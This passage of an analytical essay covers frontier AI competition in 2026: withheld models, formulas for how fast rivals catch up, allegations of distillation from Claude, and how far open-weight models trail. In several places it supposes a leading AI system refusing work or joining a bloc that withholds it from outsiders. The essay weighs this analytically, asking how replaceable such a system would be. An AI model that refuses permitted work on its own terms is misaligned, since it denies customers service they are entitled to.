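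### Models that the public can't use

All these leads are measured from public releases or from test results that developers chose to publish. Developers also hold models back, so the true leader may be further ahead than it looks. Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, about two months before the public got Fable 5 in June. Those months made a difference. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities that June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos.

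It's hard to say how far Mythos Preview was ahead overall, because its score on Anthropic's own version of the ECI isn't directly comparable with public ECI scores. Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks and shares little data with the public one, according to the web page *Epoch AI*. Mythos Preview's score of 159.2, listed in *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026), is numerically almost level with the best public score of early April.

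OpenAI has held models back. It abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and the public didn't get a newer Astra until GPT-6.2 in November. In October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, many with proofs that a computer can check. For a while, OpenAI evidently had a model better at mathematics than any it sold. How much better is unclear, because OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

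Rivals also have unreleased models. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's mathematics system, AI co-mathematician, as unreleased and without a score. Mediasat mentions a research version of Claude that took 11 days to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, which Fable 5.2 later did in 30 hours. When Fable 5.2 took the record on 9 November, OpenAI must already have had GPT-6.2 Astra, or something very close to it, since it released the model eight days later.

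If "delay" means the time between having a model and releasing it, the private lead is

private lead = public lead + leader's delay − rival's delay

Holding models back before release makes the leader's private lead longer than its public lead only if the leader does it for longer than its rivals do. Suppose the public lead is four months. If the leader holds its models back for three months and the rival for one, the private lead is six months. If the delays are reversed, it is two months. The known delays range from weeks to a few months, which is as long as many of the leads, so a company with a two-month public lead may not be ahead in private. A much longer secret lead is possible, but the leader would have to forgo a lot of revenue to keep its best model hidden while rivals released theirs.

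Developers can also release a model but withhold some of its abilities. Fable 5.2 blocks high-risk cybersecurity requests, which Anthropic sends to an older model, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 dates from May 2026, so in this field ordinary users in November were more than five months behind organisations with access to Mythos. Anthropic chose to create this gap between two groups of its own customers. The gap would give Anthropic some power over who can do such work, as long as no rival offered the same ability more freely.

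### What a lead of this size is worth

Public releases suggest that another developer takes about three months to match the leading model's abilities, and rarely more than seven. The three-month veto in the earlier test case was therefore realistic, and most customers could wait it out unless their work was urgent.

The second-best model can already do most work, so that work would not have to wait if the leading system refused it. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi judged that Fable 5.2 would not be appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommended Fable 5.2 for tasks that are unusually difficult, complex or long. A leading system might therefore be able to block a small and valuable part of the work temporarily, but almost none of the rest. It would have even less power if the same developer owned the model that could replace it, as Anthropic does with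 Opus 5.5, because the developer could send the refused work to that model.

A decisive strategic advantage would take far more than a three-month lead at the recent pace of progress. Such a lead is about 3.5 ECI points, roughly the gap between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, and having the better of those models did not bring anyone close to controlling the world. Three months could mean a much larger gap in capability if AI systems doing AI research greatly sped up progress.

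Short leads also make it hard for one trained model to hold a bloc together. The bloc's other members would accept its terms partly because they expected it to stay indispensable. The median record-holder, however, has lost the top spot after seven weeks. A developer like OpenAI, which had the best model for most of two years, could be a steadier leader, but only if each new model kept to its predecessor's terms.

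## How rival developers catch up

A developer that is behind has an easier job than the leader, even if it never trains on the leader's outputs, because the leader has already shown which ideas work and paid for the attempts that failed. When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, three months before the full release, it showed how much better a model does on hard problems if it reasons at length before answering. Rivals could start working on the same thing without OpenAI's code. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that this change was worth as much as ten times more compute in pre-training, the long first stage of training.

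Much of the know-how is public. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that used only published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, which any follower could have downloaded. A small model trained on the 2025 text needed a twelfth of the compute to do as well as it did with the 2019 text. Switching from the older recipe to the newer one cut the compute to a little over a quarter. The experiment used about 400,000 times less compute than DeepSeek used for one of its 2025 models, so the savings may be different at the frontier.

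People also take what they know to new employers. An engineer who has seen which experiments failed can save the next company from repeating them. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, an opinionated ranking from early that year, describes a "massive talent exodus" from OpenAI and heavy spending on recruits by Meta and xAI. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much knowledge recruits brought with them.

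Improving chips help rival developers catch up. Compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). At that rate, a developer that trains two years after the leader gets more than twice as much compute for the same money.

### A formula for the lag

Probably the biggest advantage of coming later is that the same result takes less computation. Suppose the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of r each year, the catch-up rate, and the leader has k times as much compute as the follower. If the leader needs compute C to reach some level today, then t years from now that level will need only C/r^t. The follower has C/k, so it gets there when r^t = k, which gives

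lag in years = ln k / ln r

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the follower's own compute also grows by a factor of g each year, the two effects multiply and the lag is shorter:

lag in years = ln k / (ln r + ln g)

A follower that spends the same amount every year still has g = 1.5 because chips improve. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year according to *From AGI to ASI* and about fivefold according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A follower that matches the leader's growth therefore has a g of at least 4. The table shows the lag for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute.

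| Catch-up rate r | Compute stays fixed | Same spending, better chips (g = 1.5) | Compute grows fourfold a year (g = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months (2.1 years) | 18 months | 11 months |
| 6 | 15 months (1.3 years) | 13 months | 9 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 16 | 10 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 60 | 7 months | 6 months | 5 months |

Because the formula is logarithmic, a hundredfold disadvantage in compute only doubles these lags. The formula also fits the typical three-month wait before another developer matches a record-setting model. With r = 10 and g = 4, it gives a three-month lag for a rival with about 40% of the leader's compute. But the fit may be partly coincidence, because the leading developers work in parallel.

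A rival that matches a model the leader has already released may still be behind the leader. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates an "access effect", which lets more developers reach a given level of capability, from a "performance effect", which lets every developer get further with the compute it has. The access effect helps rivals match the released model, but the leader can use the performance effect to move beyond it.

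### How fast the required compute falls

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates of r from about 3 to 60. The low figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers pre-training between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that study looked at 231 models and found that the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The required compute therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of about 1.8 to 6.3.

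*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, gives a central estimate of 6 for r. It first estimates how much extra compute alone raises capability, using three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the models within each family in the same way but at different sizes. It then calculates that the best models improved by 0.297 units a year on the paper's scale beyond what their extra compute could explain. Each increase of one in the natural logarithm of compute raised capability by 0.168 units, so r = e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

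The first step uses data from only 12 models. The two oldest Llama families give rates of 5 and 4, and the newest gives 20. With statistical error, the range is 1 to 50. A follower whose compute stays fixed would never catch up at a rate of 1, but at a rate of 50 it would need only seven months, even with a tenth of the leader's compute.

The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The paper uses a simpler method. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis' index, its author found the models that had reached the score with the least training compute so far, and fitted a line to them to see how fast the minimum compute fell. The median rate was 16× per year and a weighted average was about 60×. The author's best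 guess is 20×, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×.

The average is much higher than the median partly because the line for one score level falls by a factor of 30,000 a year, while the line for the next level up falls by a factor of two. The full post also compares two models from Alibaba. The newer one, released seven and a half months after the other, performed better with about a tenth of the training compute.

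Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped write the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that two models were driving the result, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both were widely thought to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient training, which would exaggerate the efficiency gains of later models. When the author removed them, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew the point. He still thinks the method overstates catch-up, because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and because reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. But he agreed that 3 is too low. Their forecasts for the following year were much closer than the headline numbers. At one score level, Shah forecast a fall of about 13 times, and the author had forecast 20.

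Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and settles on about 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. At 10, a follower whose compute is a tenth of the leader's and not growing would lag by one year. Across the full range, the lag would be between seven months and more than three years. Ten is a reasonable working figure, but it is too uncertain to predict how far behind any particular developer will be.

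### Savings that only appear at scale

The formula also assumes that a better method saves everyone the same proportion of compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models with and without modern techniques and comparing how much compute the models needed to reach the same result. Most of the techniques saved less than half the compute. Together, the techniques improved efficiency less than tenfold, and by about the same factor at every model size tested.

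The exception was the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over the LSTM, the design it replaced, grew with the size of the training run. Epoch AI interprets the results as a 6.3-fold saving in compute at one scale and a 26-fold saving at 30 times that scale. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the amounts of compute used in 2023. They found that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. They concluded that developers with more compute had gained more from better algorithms than those with less.

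That would favour the leader, but probably not by enough to stop a well-funded rival from catching up. If the saving kept growing at the pace between Epoch AI's two readings, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would save about 2.6 times less from the same switch, which is still a great deal. The disadvantage would be far greater for a university with a millionth of the compute. Small developers would also struggle to discover such methods, because a method that helps only in large training runs can look useless in small ones, but they could read about it once someone else had tested it.

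The evidence from Gundlach and colleagues is fairly thin. The largest network in their experiments had 29 million parameters, and according to Epoch AI, the extrapolation covers about five powers of ten. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's advantage at 10 to 50 times at large scale, while Gundlach and colleagues' trend implies 352 times by 2023. Their analysis also stops at 2023, before reasoning models, and doesn't test the effect of better data. Epoch AI notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most gains depend on scale.

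In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold at the frontier, while improvements shared across the industry were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. They expect developers without enough compute to fall behind at the frontier. However, the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold. A follower with little compute can therefore keep reaching older levels of performance without ever getting near the frontier.

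Mertens and colleagues also found that, even after allowing for release date, one model could get 40 times as much out of its compute as another from the same developer. That difference is larger than most plausible gaps in compute between the leading companies, so a good or bad training run can easily outweigh a difference in compute.

### xAI, Meta and Mistral

The ECI gives a rough measure of each developer's lag, which is the time since the frontier's trend line passed that developer's best score. The lag grows by a month for every month the developer goes without releasing a better model.

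xAI, founded in 2023, was 11.5 months behind in April 2025 and only one month behind that July, when it released Grok 4. Part of the explanation is simply that it bought a lot of chips. FutureSearch credited it with a cluster of 100,000 H100s and ranked it second in compute, behind Google. In terms of the formula, xAI reduced k and didn't have to wait for r. It wasn't especially efficient. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and reached a similar level with far less estimated compute. FutureSearch ranked xAI only fourth of five for the quality of its models, and called Grok 4 and its successor underwhelming, so the one-month lag may have flattered it. By mid-August 2026 xAI was a little over five months behind Anthropic. Compute got it close to the front but hasn't kept it there.

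The formula fails most clearly for Meta, which was five months behind the leader in July 2024 and 19.5 months behind in February 2026. With r = 10 and fixed compute, a 19.5-month lag would mean that the leader had over 40 times as much compute as Meta, which is implausible because Meta has one of the largest stocks of AI chips in the world. FutureSearch ranked Meta third in compute and called Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, "a bust". About half of the lag already existed when Llama 4 came out, and the rest built up over the next ten months, when Meta released nothing better.

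Meta quickly closed most of its gap with Anthropic in 2026. At the start of the year, FutureSearch doubted that Meta's expensive hiring was working. In April, after reorganising its AI work around a new team, Meta released Muse Spark, and by mid-August its best model was about six months behind Anthropic's. Meta had plenty of chips throughout, so the new people and methods are the most likely explanation, although one recovery can't prove it.

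*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses Mistral, a Paris company also founded in 2023, as its example of Europe's leading frontier developer. Mistral was 4.6 months behind the leader in July 2024 but 17.8 months behind in February 2026. To be no further behind by November, it would have needed to gain about 11 ECI points in nine months. The formula would explain its February lag if the leader had about 30 times as much compute and Mistral's compute wasn't growing. A compute gap that large is plausible for a start-up competing with some of the richest companies in the world, but the lag doesn't show that compute held Mistral back, because Meta's lag was just as long without such a gap.

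### When catch-up fails

Followers can keep a lead short if they have a reasonable fraction of the leader's compute, expand it about as fast, and learn or rediscover the leader's methods within months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have mostly met these conditions relative to one another. A lead can last much longer if even one condition isn't met.

If the leader's compute grows by a factor of G each year and the follower's by g, the gap k widens by G/g a year, and each year's leading model takes longer to match than the last. The lag grows each year by

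ln(G/g) / (ln r + ln g) years

If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year while the follower's spending stays flat, the follower gains only from better chips. Its lag then grows by about four months a year if r = 10, and by about eight months a year if r = 3. If the follower's compute doesn't grow and the compute gap widens by a factor of r each year, the lag grows by a year every year, so the follower moves through the levels of capability at half the leader's speed. If the gap widens faster than that, the follower is slower still.

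Whether customers would care that a rival's model is weaker depends on the work they need done. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that developers on small budgets would eventually come close to the best, because extra compute brings diminishing returns. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, proved that this holds for any measure with an upper limit, such as the share of bugs a model fixes correctly, because the gap shrinks toward zero as both developers approach the limit. If the measure has no upper limit, as with the length of the projects a model can finish, the gap generally persists unless the measure rises extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm). A leader that refused routine work would therefore become easier to replace over time, even if its compute advantage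 kept growing, but customers who always want longer and harder projects done would still need it.

Secrecy would lower r (the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year) for followers but not for the leader. Mertens and colleagues found that private and shared methods had contributed about equally to making small models more efficient, so developers still share much that they could withhold. If r fell from 10 to 3 for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, its lag would roughly double, from one year to two.

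A follower that relies on the leader's discoveries also has less to borrow as it gets closer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes this effect in a mathematical model of a follower catching up with a leader that has stopped. The model assumes, based on a scenario, that the follower starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up. At the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from borrowed knowledge. If it has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in only 4.4 months. A leader like Anthropic would therefore lose less of its lead during a pause to an imitator than to OpenAI, which does a lot of its own research.

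Finally, rivals can fail to catch up if one developer keeps the best researchers. FutureSearch ranked Anthropic last of five American developers in compute and data, but first in model quality and in talent, with the fewest departures. It predicted that Anthropic would lead at the end of 2026, and Anthropic did take the ECI record that November. These rankings are one forecaster's opinion, and OpenAI had held the record for most of the previous two years. But along with Meta's long slump, they suggest that a rival with more chips can stay behind for a year or more if it lacks the people to use them well.

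## Training on a stronger model's outputs

A follower can also train its model on answers collected from the leader's model, a method researchers call distillation. Developers routinely distill their own large models into small, cheap versions. The practice becomes contentious when the stronger model (the teacher) belongs to a rival, because the leading developers' terms of service forbid customers to build competing models from the answers they buy.

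### From full probabilities to plain text

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described the original form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The weaker model (the student) learns from the probability that the teacher gives to every possible answer. Suppose a text breaks off after "The capital of Australia is". The teacher might give "Canberra" a probability of 90%, "Sydney" 6% and "Melbourne" 2%, with the rest spread over thousands of other words. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

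loss = −Σ q(w) ln p(w)

where q(w) is the teacher's probability for the next word w, p(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. From one example, the student therefore learns the right answer and also which wrong answers are nearly right. On a test of 10,000 handwritten digits, a large network made 67 mistakes and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller one also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made only 74.

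Someone who buys answers from a closed model usually sees only the words, which in the example are "Canberra" most of the time and "Sydney" now and then. A huge number of samples would reveal the model's probabilities, but an outsider normally gets only one sample at each point in a long answer, and so needs many more examples to learn as much. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" is a better name for this weaker form of distillation. The leader can train on the full probabilities from its own models, including those it hasn't released.

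### What a student can learn from text

A stronger model's text is enough to teach a student model how to lay out an answer, how to work through a type of problem, and which tool commands to give as an agent and in what order. Whether the student can do the same on new problems depends heavily on its base model, the network produced by pre-training.

An early test was discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. But more targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training data didn't cover well. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that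 a developer would do better to improve its base model, since closing the gap by imitation alone would take an unwieldy amount of data.

Distillation looked much more powerful once models began writing out their reasoning before answering. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its reasoning model R1. One student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest, close to R1's 79.8%. When DeepSeek trained the same base model with large-scale reinforcement learning instead, it scored only 47%. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used just 1,000 examples, with reasoning taken from a Google model, to raise another 32-billion-parameter model's score on the same contest from about 27% to 50%.

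These results contradict the earlier one less than they seem to. The students of 2025 had far better base models, which had probably already learned most of the mathematics and needed examples of how to use it. The examples also covered the kind of problem on the test. Both sets of students learned from the teacher's full reasoning, which developers of closed models now mostly hide. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic considers transcripts of its models' reasoning the most valuable data for someone trying to copy them.

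Reinforcement learning limits this approach more firmly, because the student has to learn from its own attempts and a teacher's answers can't replace them. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing, according to Interconnects. The teacher can still write the problems and grade the attempts, which saves a follower a lot of work, but the follower needs its own chips for the rest of the training.

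### The allegations of February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, censorship-safe answers to political questions |
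| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agents and tool use, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming by agents, tool use |

Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions and had traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model in the meantime, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

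None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek eleven days earlier, in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. TechInformed quotes Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, who suggested that Anthropic may have gone public to strengthen the case against selling chips to China. Others saw some irony in the complaint, since Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion a few months before to settle a lawsuit from authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*).

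Anthropic's legal position is weak. US copyright protects only works by human authors, so a developer probably doesn't own the copyright in its model's answers, and it would have to sue for breach of contract instead.

By September, Anthropic was attributing more exchanges, nearly 200 million, to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

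### The dispute over Kimi K3

The US government made its own accusation that July, a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it claimed could compete with the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to help develop K3. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some experts doubted Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models launched so close together.

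The gap of about five weeks was too short to build a flagship model around another model's answers, but long enough to collect some for the last stage of training, as MiniMax's overnight switch suggests. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models. The company told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to the architecture, and *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the accusation. Moonshot's explanation and Kratsios' could both be partly true.

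Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened financial sanctions and addition to the Entity List, which restricts a foreign company's access to American technology. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*.

The threat probably didn't lead to much. In late November, The Business Times attributed Moonshot's troubles to better safeguards at American companies and to a new rule on chips in overseas data centres, which applies to Chinese companies generally. It mentioned no sanctions on Moonshot itself. An Entity List designation might not have stopped Moonshot either. The US put Z.ai on the list in January 2025, and Z.ai later released GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026.

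American AI companies disagreed over how to respond. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published an open letter asking Washington not to restrict open-weight models. According to Clubic's *Microsoft défend l'IA open-weight au moment où Washington envisage de nouvelles restrictions*, the letter defends distillation as ordinary engineering and asks for narrow rules against unauthorised use. Google and OpenAI signed within days, but Anthropic didn't. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that OpenAI was defending a practice it had accused DeepSeek of, and that Nvidia sells more chips if many companies build models. Anthropic has an equally obvious interest in stopping others from copying Claude.

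### How much of the catch-up it explains

Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of the Chinese developers it accused depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, also thinks distillation is part of the reason for their progress. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes him in support of sanctions, though it concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a model gains from distillation.

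Lambert, writing in Interconnects, doubts that distillation was crucial even to the later stages of training. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. Olmo 3 was trained on 20 billion tokens of example answers, and he thinks ten times as much would have been reasonable. So the two companies had enough to improve their models meaningfully, and at least a thousand times more than Gudibande and colleagues used. But Lambert warns that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, and finding out which answers help is a research problem. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. The s1 experiment shows that as few as 1,000 examples can matter a great deal, but mostly for a model that hasn't yet learned to reason at length, which DeepSeek's already had.

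Followers can also keep up by buying training environments, the simulated workplaces and checkable tasks that reinforcement learning needs. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes a market in which the leading American developers pay enormous sums for new environments, and followers, many of them Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. A follower can get much of the leader's training this way without querying the leader's model.

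The catch-up formula also doesn't show whether distillation helps models catch up. Researchers estimate the catch-up rate from models that may themselves have learned from stronger ones, so the rate probably already includes some of the effect of distillation. Distillation may therefore have shortened Chinese models' lag, even though the formula can give about their actual lag with plausible inputs.

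Lambert seems closer to the truth than Anthropic for these developers as a whole. Distillation can't supply the base model or the student's own attempts in reinforcement learning, and those take most of the compute. It probably matters more for particular skills, such as using tools, when one model is clearly the best teacher. Lambert also sees distillation as a way for a company short of chips to get more compute, because the teacher's owner does the computing and the follower pays by the token. That makes it most useful to followers in China, who have the most trouble buying chips.

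A model trained on a stronger model's outputs can catch up with it or even surpass it. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from unreleased versions of Opus. A rival would find this harder because it can learn only from the models the leader sells access to.

### What happened when Anthropic tightened its defences

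On 12 October 2026, Anthropic said that because of new safeguards, distillers were obtaining 10 to 100 times less of Claude's reasoning, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. This offered a rough test of whether the accused developers depended heavily on Claude. If they did, their next models should have been late or disappointing.

The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because of the safeguards, which also slowed Moonshot. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, relays a report that DeepSeek was also affected. This is better evidence than the February allegations because it concerns what happened to the followers when they lost access, and some of it comes from people who know the companies. It suggests that distillation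 had been saving the followers significant time.

It is unclear how much Anthropic's defences against distillation slow other developers, because a new rule on overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, only five weeks after Anthropic's announcement. One source expected that rule to push GLM-5.5 into 2027. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects the defences to delay smaller updates in the near term because they affect the later stages of training. He thinks the limits on computing will do more damage to flagship models, which need huge pre-training runs. Z.ai still released an update, GLM-5.4, in late November. Anthropic also measured its figure itself, and it admits that it doesn't know how long the safeguards will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment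 protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's models as data from Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to get, according to one of The Business Times' sources. Those models trail Anthropic's, so they are less useful to Moonshot, but they are still stronger than its own. One developer's defences against distillation therefore have limited effect unless its closest rivals adopt them too.

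### Selling access or keeping the lead

The surest defence against distillation is to stop selling the model. In a hypothetical example, a leader would be four months ahead if it kept its best model to itself, but only three months ahead if it sold access. If sales would bring in $5 billion a month, withholding the model for all four months would mean giving up $20 billion for one extra month of lead. Few companies would do that for commercial reasons alone. The choice would be much harder if the model were more valuable inside the company, for example by greatly speeding up its research.

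Developers have so far preferred to keep selling access and hide the most useful part of the output, the reasoning. This has drawbacks too. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. Since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests, even though its filters sometimes block legitimate customers (fewer than one request in a thousand, by its own count). Some software developers have also had to rework their products. AI developers could go further and offer a model only inside their own products, which would make large-scale collection of its outputs harder but lose the companies that build on it. In February, Interconnects predicted that no leading developer would take that risk soon.

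If a leading system joined a bloc and refused to work for outsiders, developers outside the bloc could no longer use it or train their own models on its new outputs. That would make the system somewhat harder to replace. But those developers could still train on the outputs they had already collected, or on those of any capable model outside the bloc. Just Security cites research suggesting that unauthorised distillation can weaken a model's safeguards, so the resulting models might also accept work that the leading system refused.

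## How far open-weight models trail

Customers refused by a leading system could also turn to an open-weight model, which anyone can download. How much that would help depends on how far these models trail the best closed ones. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to about ten months, and much of the spread comes from differences in how researchers measure the lag.

### Measuring the lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to take an open model's score and look up when a closed model first scored as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level.

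By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had released a better open model. A lag measured on release day therefore understates how far open models usually trail. For example, if open developers release a new best model every two months, and each is three months behind at release, the lag ranges from three to five months and averages four.

A lag gives the age of the closed model that an open one has matched, not the time it will take to match today's leader. In June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' main index, matching a GPT-5.4 model from 3.4 months earlier. But yaroslavvb (2026) points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60. An open model with a short lag can still score far below the leader if the leader has just made a jump.

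Epoch AI estimates that open models trailed the frontier by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the latest date on which that model could plausibly have matched the frontier. To allow for chance in the scores, it refits the ECI many times on randomly resampled results, and counts the open model as a match if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the refits. This rule favors open models, and requiring a strictly higher score would raise the average lag to six months. The average gap of eight ECI points also fits six months better, since the frontier takes between six and seven months to gain that much.

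Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, fitted trends to METR's time horizons, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*.

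| Source | Measure | Open models | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | ECI | best available, 2023 to 2025 | October 2025 | 3 months (about 7 points) |
| Epoch AI | ECI | best available, January to May 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months (8 points) |
| CAISI | benchmarks in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | about 8 months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
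| AISI | hacking tasks and simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | METR time horizons | trend for open models | September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly | best open models | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | cybersecurity version of the ECI | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
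| Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | several flagship models at release | December 2026 | about 2 to 6 months |

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, but that figure does not measure how far open-weight models trail. It includes closed Chinese models, and it covers a period when the strongest open models came from Meta and Mistral.

### Why the estimates differ

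A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the best open models matched closed models' earlier scores roughly four to six months later on public tests and eight to ten months later on private ones. Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score by more than it improves the model's work for customers. This is much harder when the questions are private. Few benchmarks had results for every important model, so the comparison relied on judgement about which cases to leave out. However, Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that its own four-month figure probably understates the gap.

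How far DeepSeek V4 Pro appears to trail depends heavily on the benchmarks used. On those DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, some of them private, it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The measured gap also depends on which fields are tested. On six of CAISI's nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within seven percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It trailed by 33 to 39 points on the other three, which tested hacking, abstract puzzles and translating programs between programming languages. Anyone who tested only mathematics and science would conclude that open models had nearly caught up.

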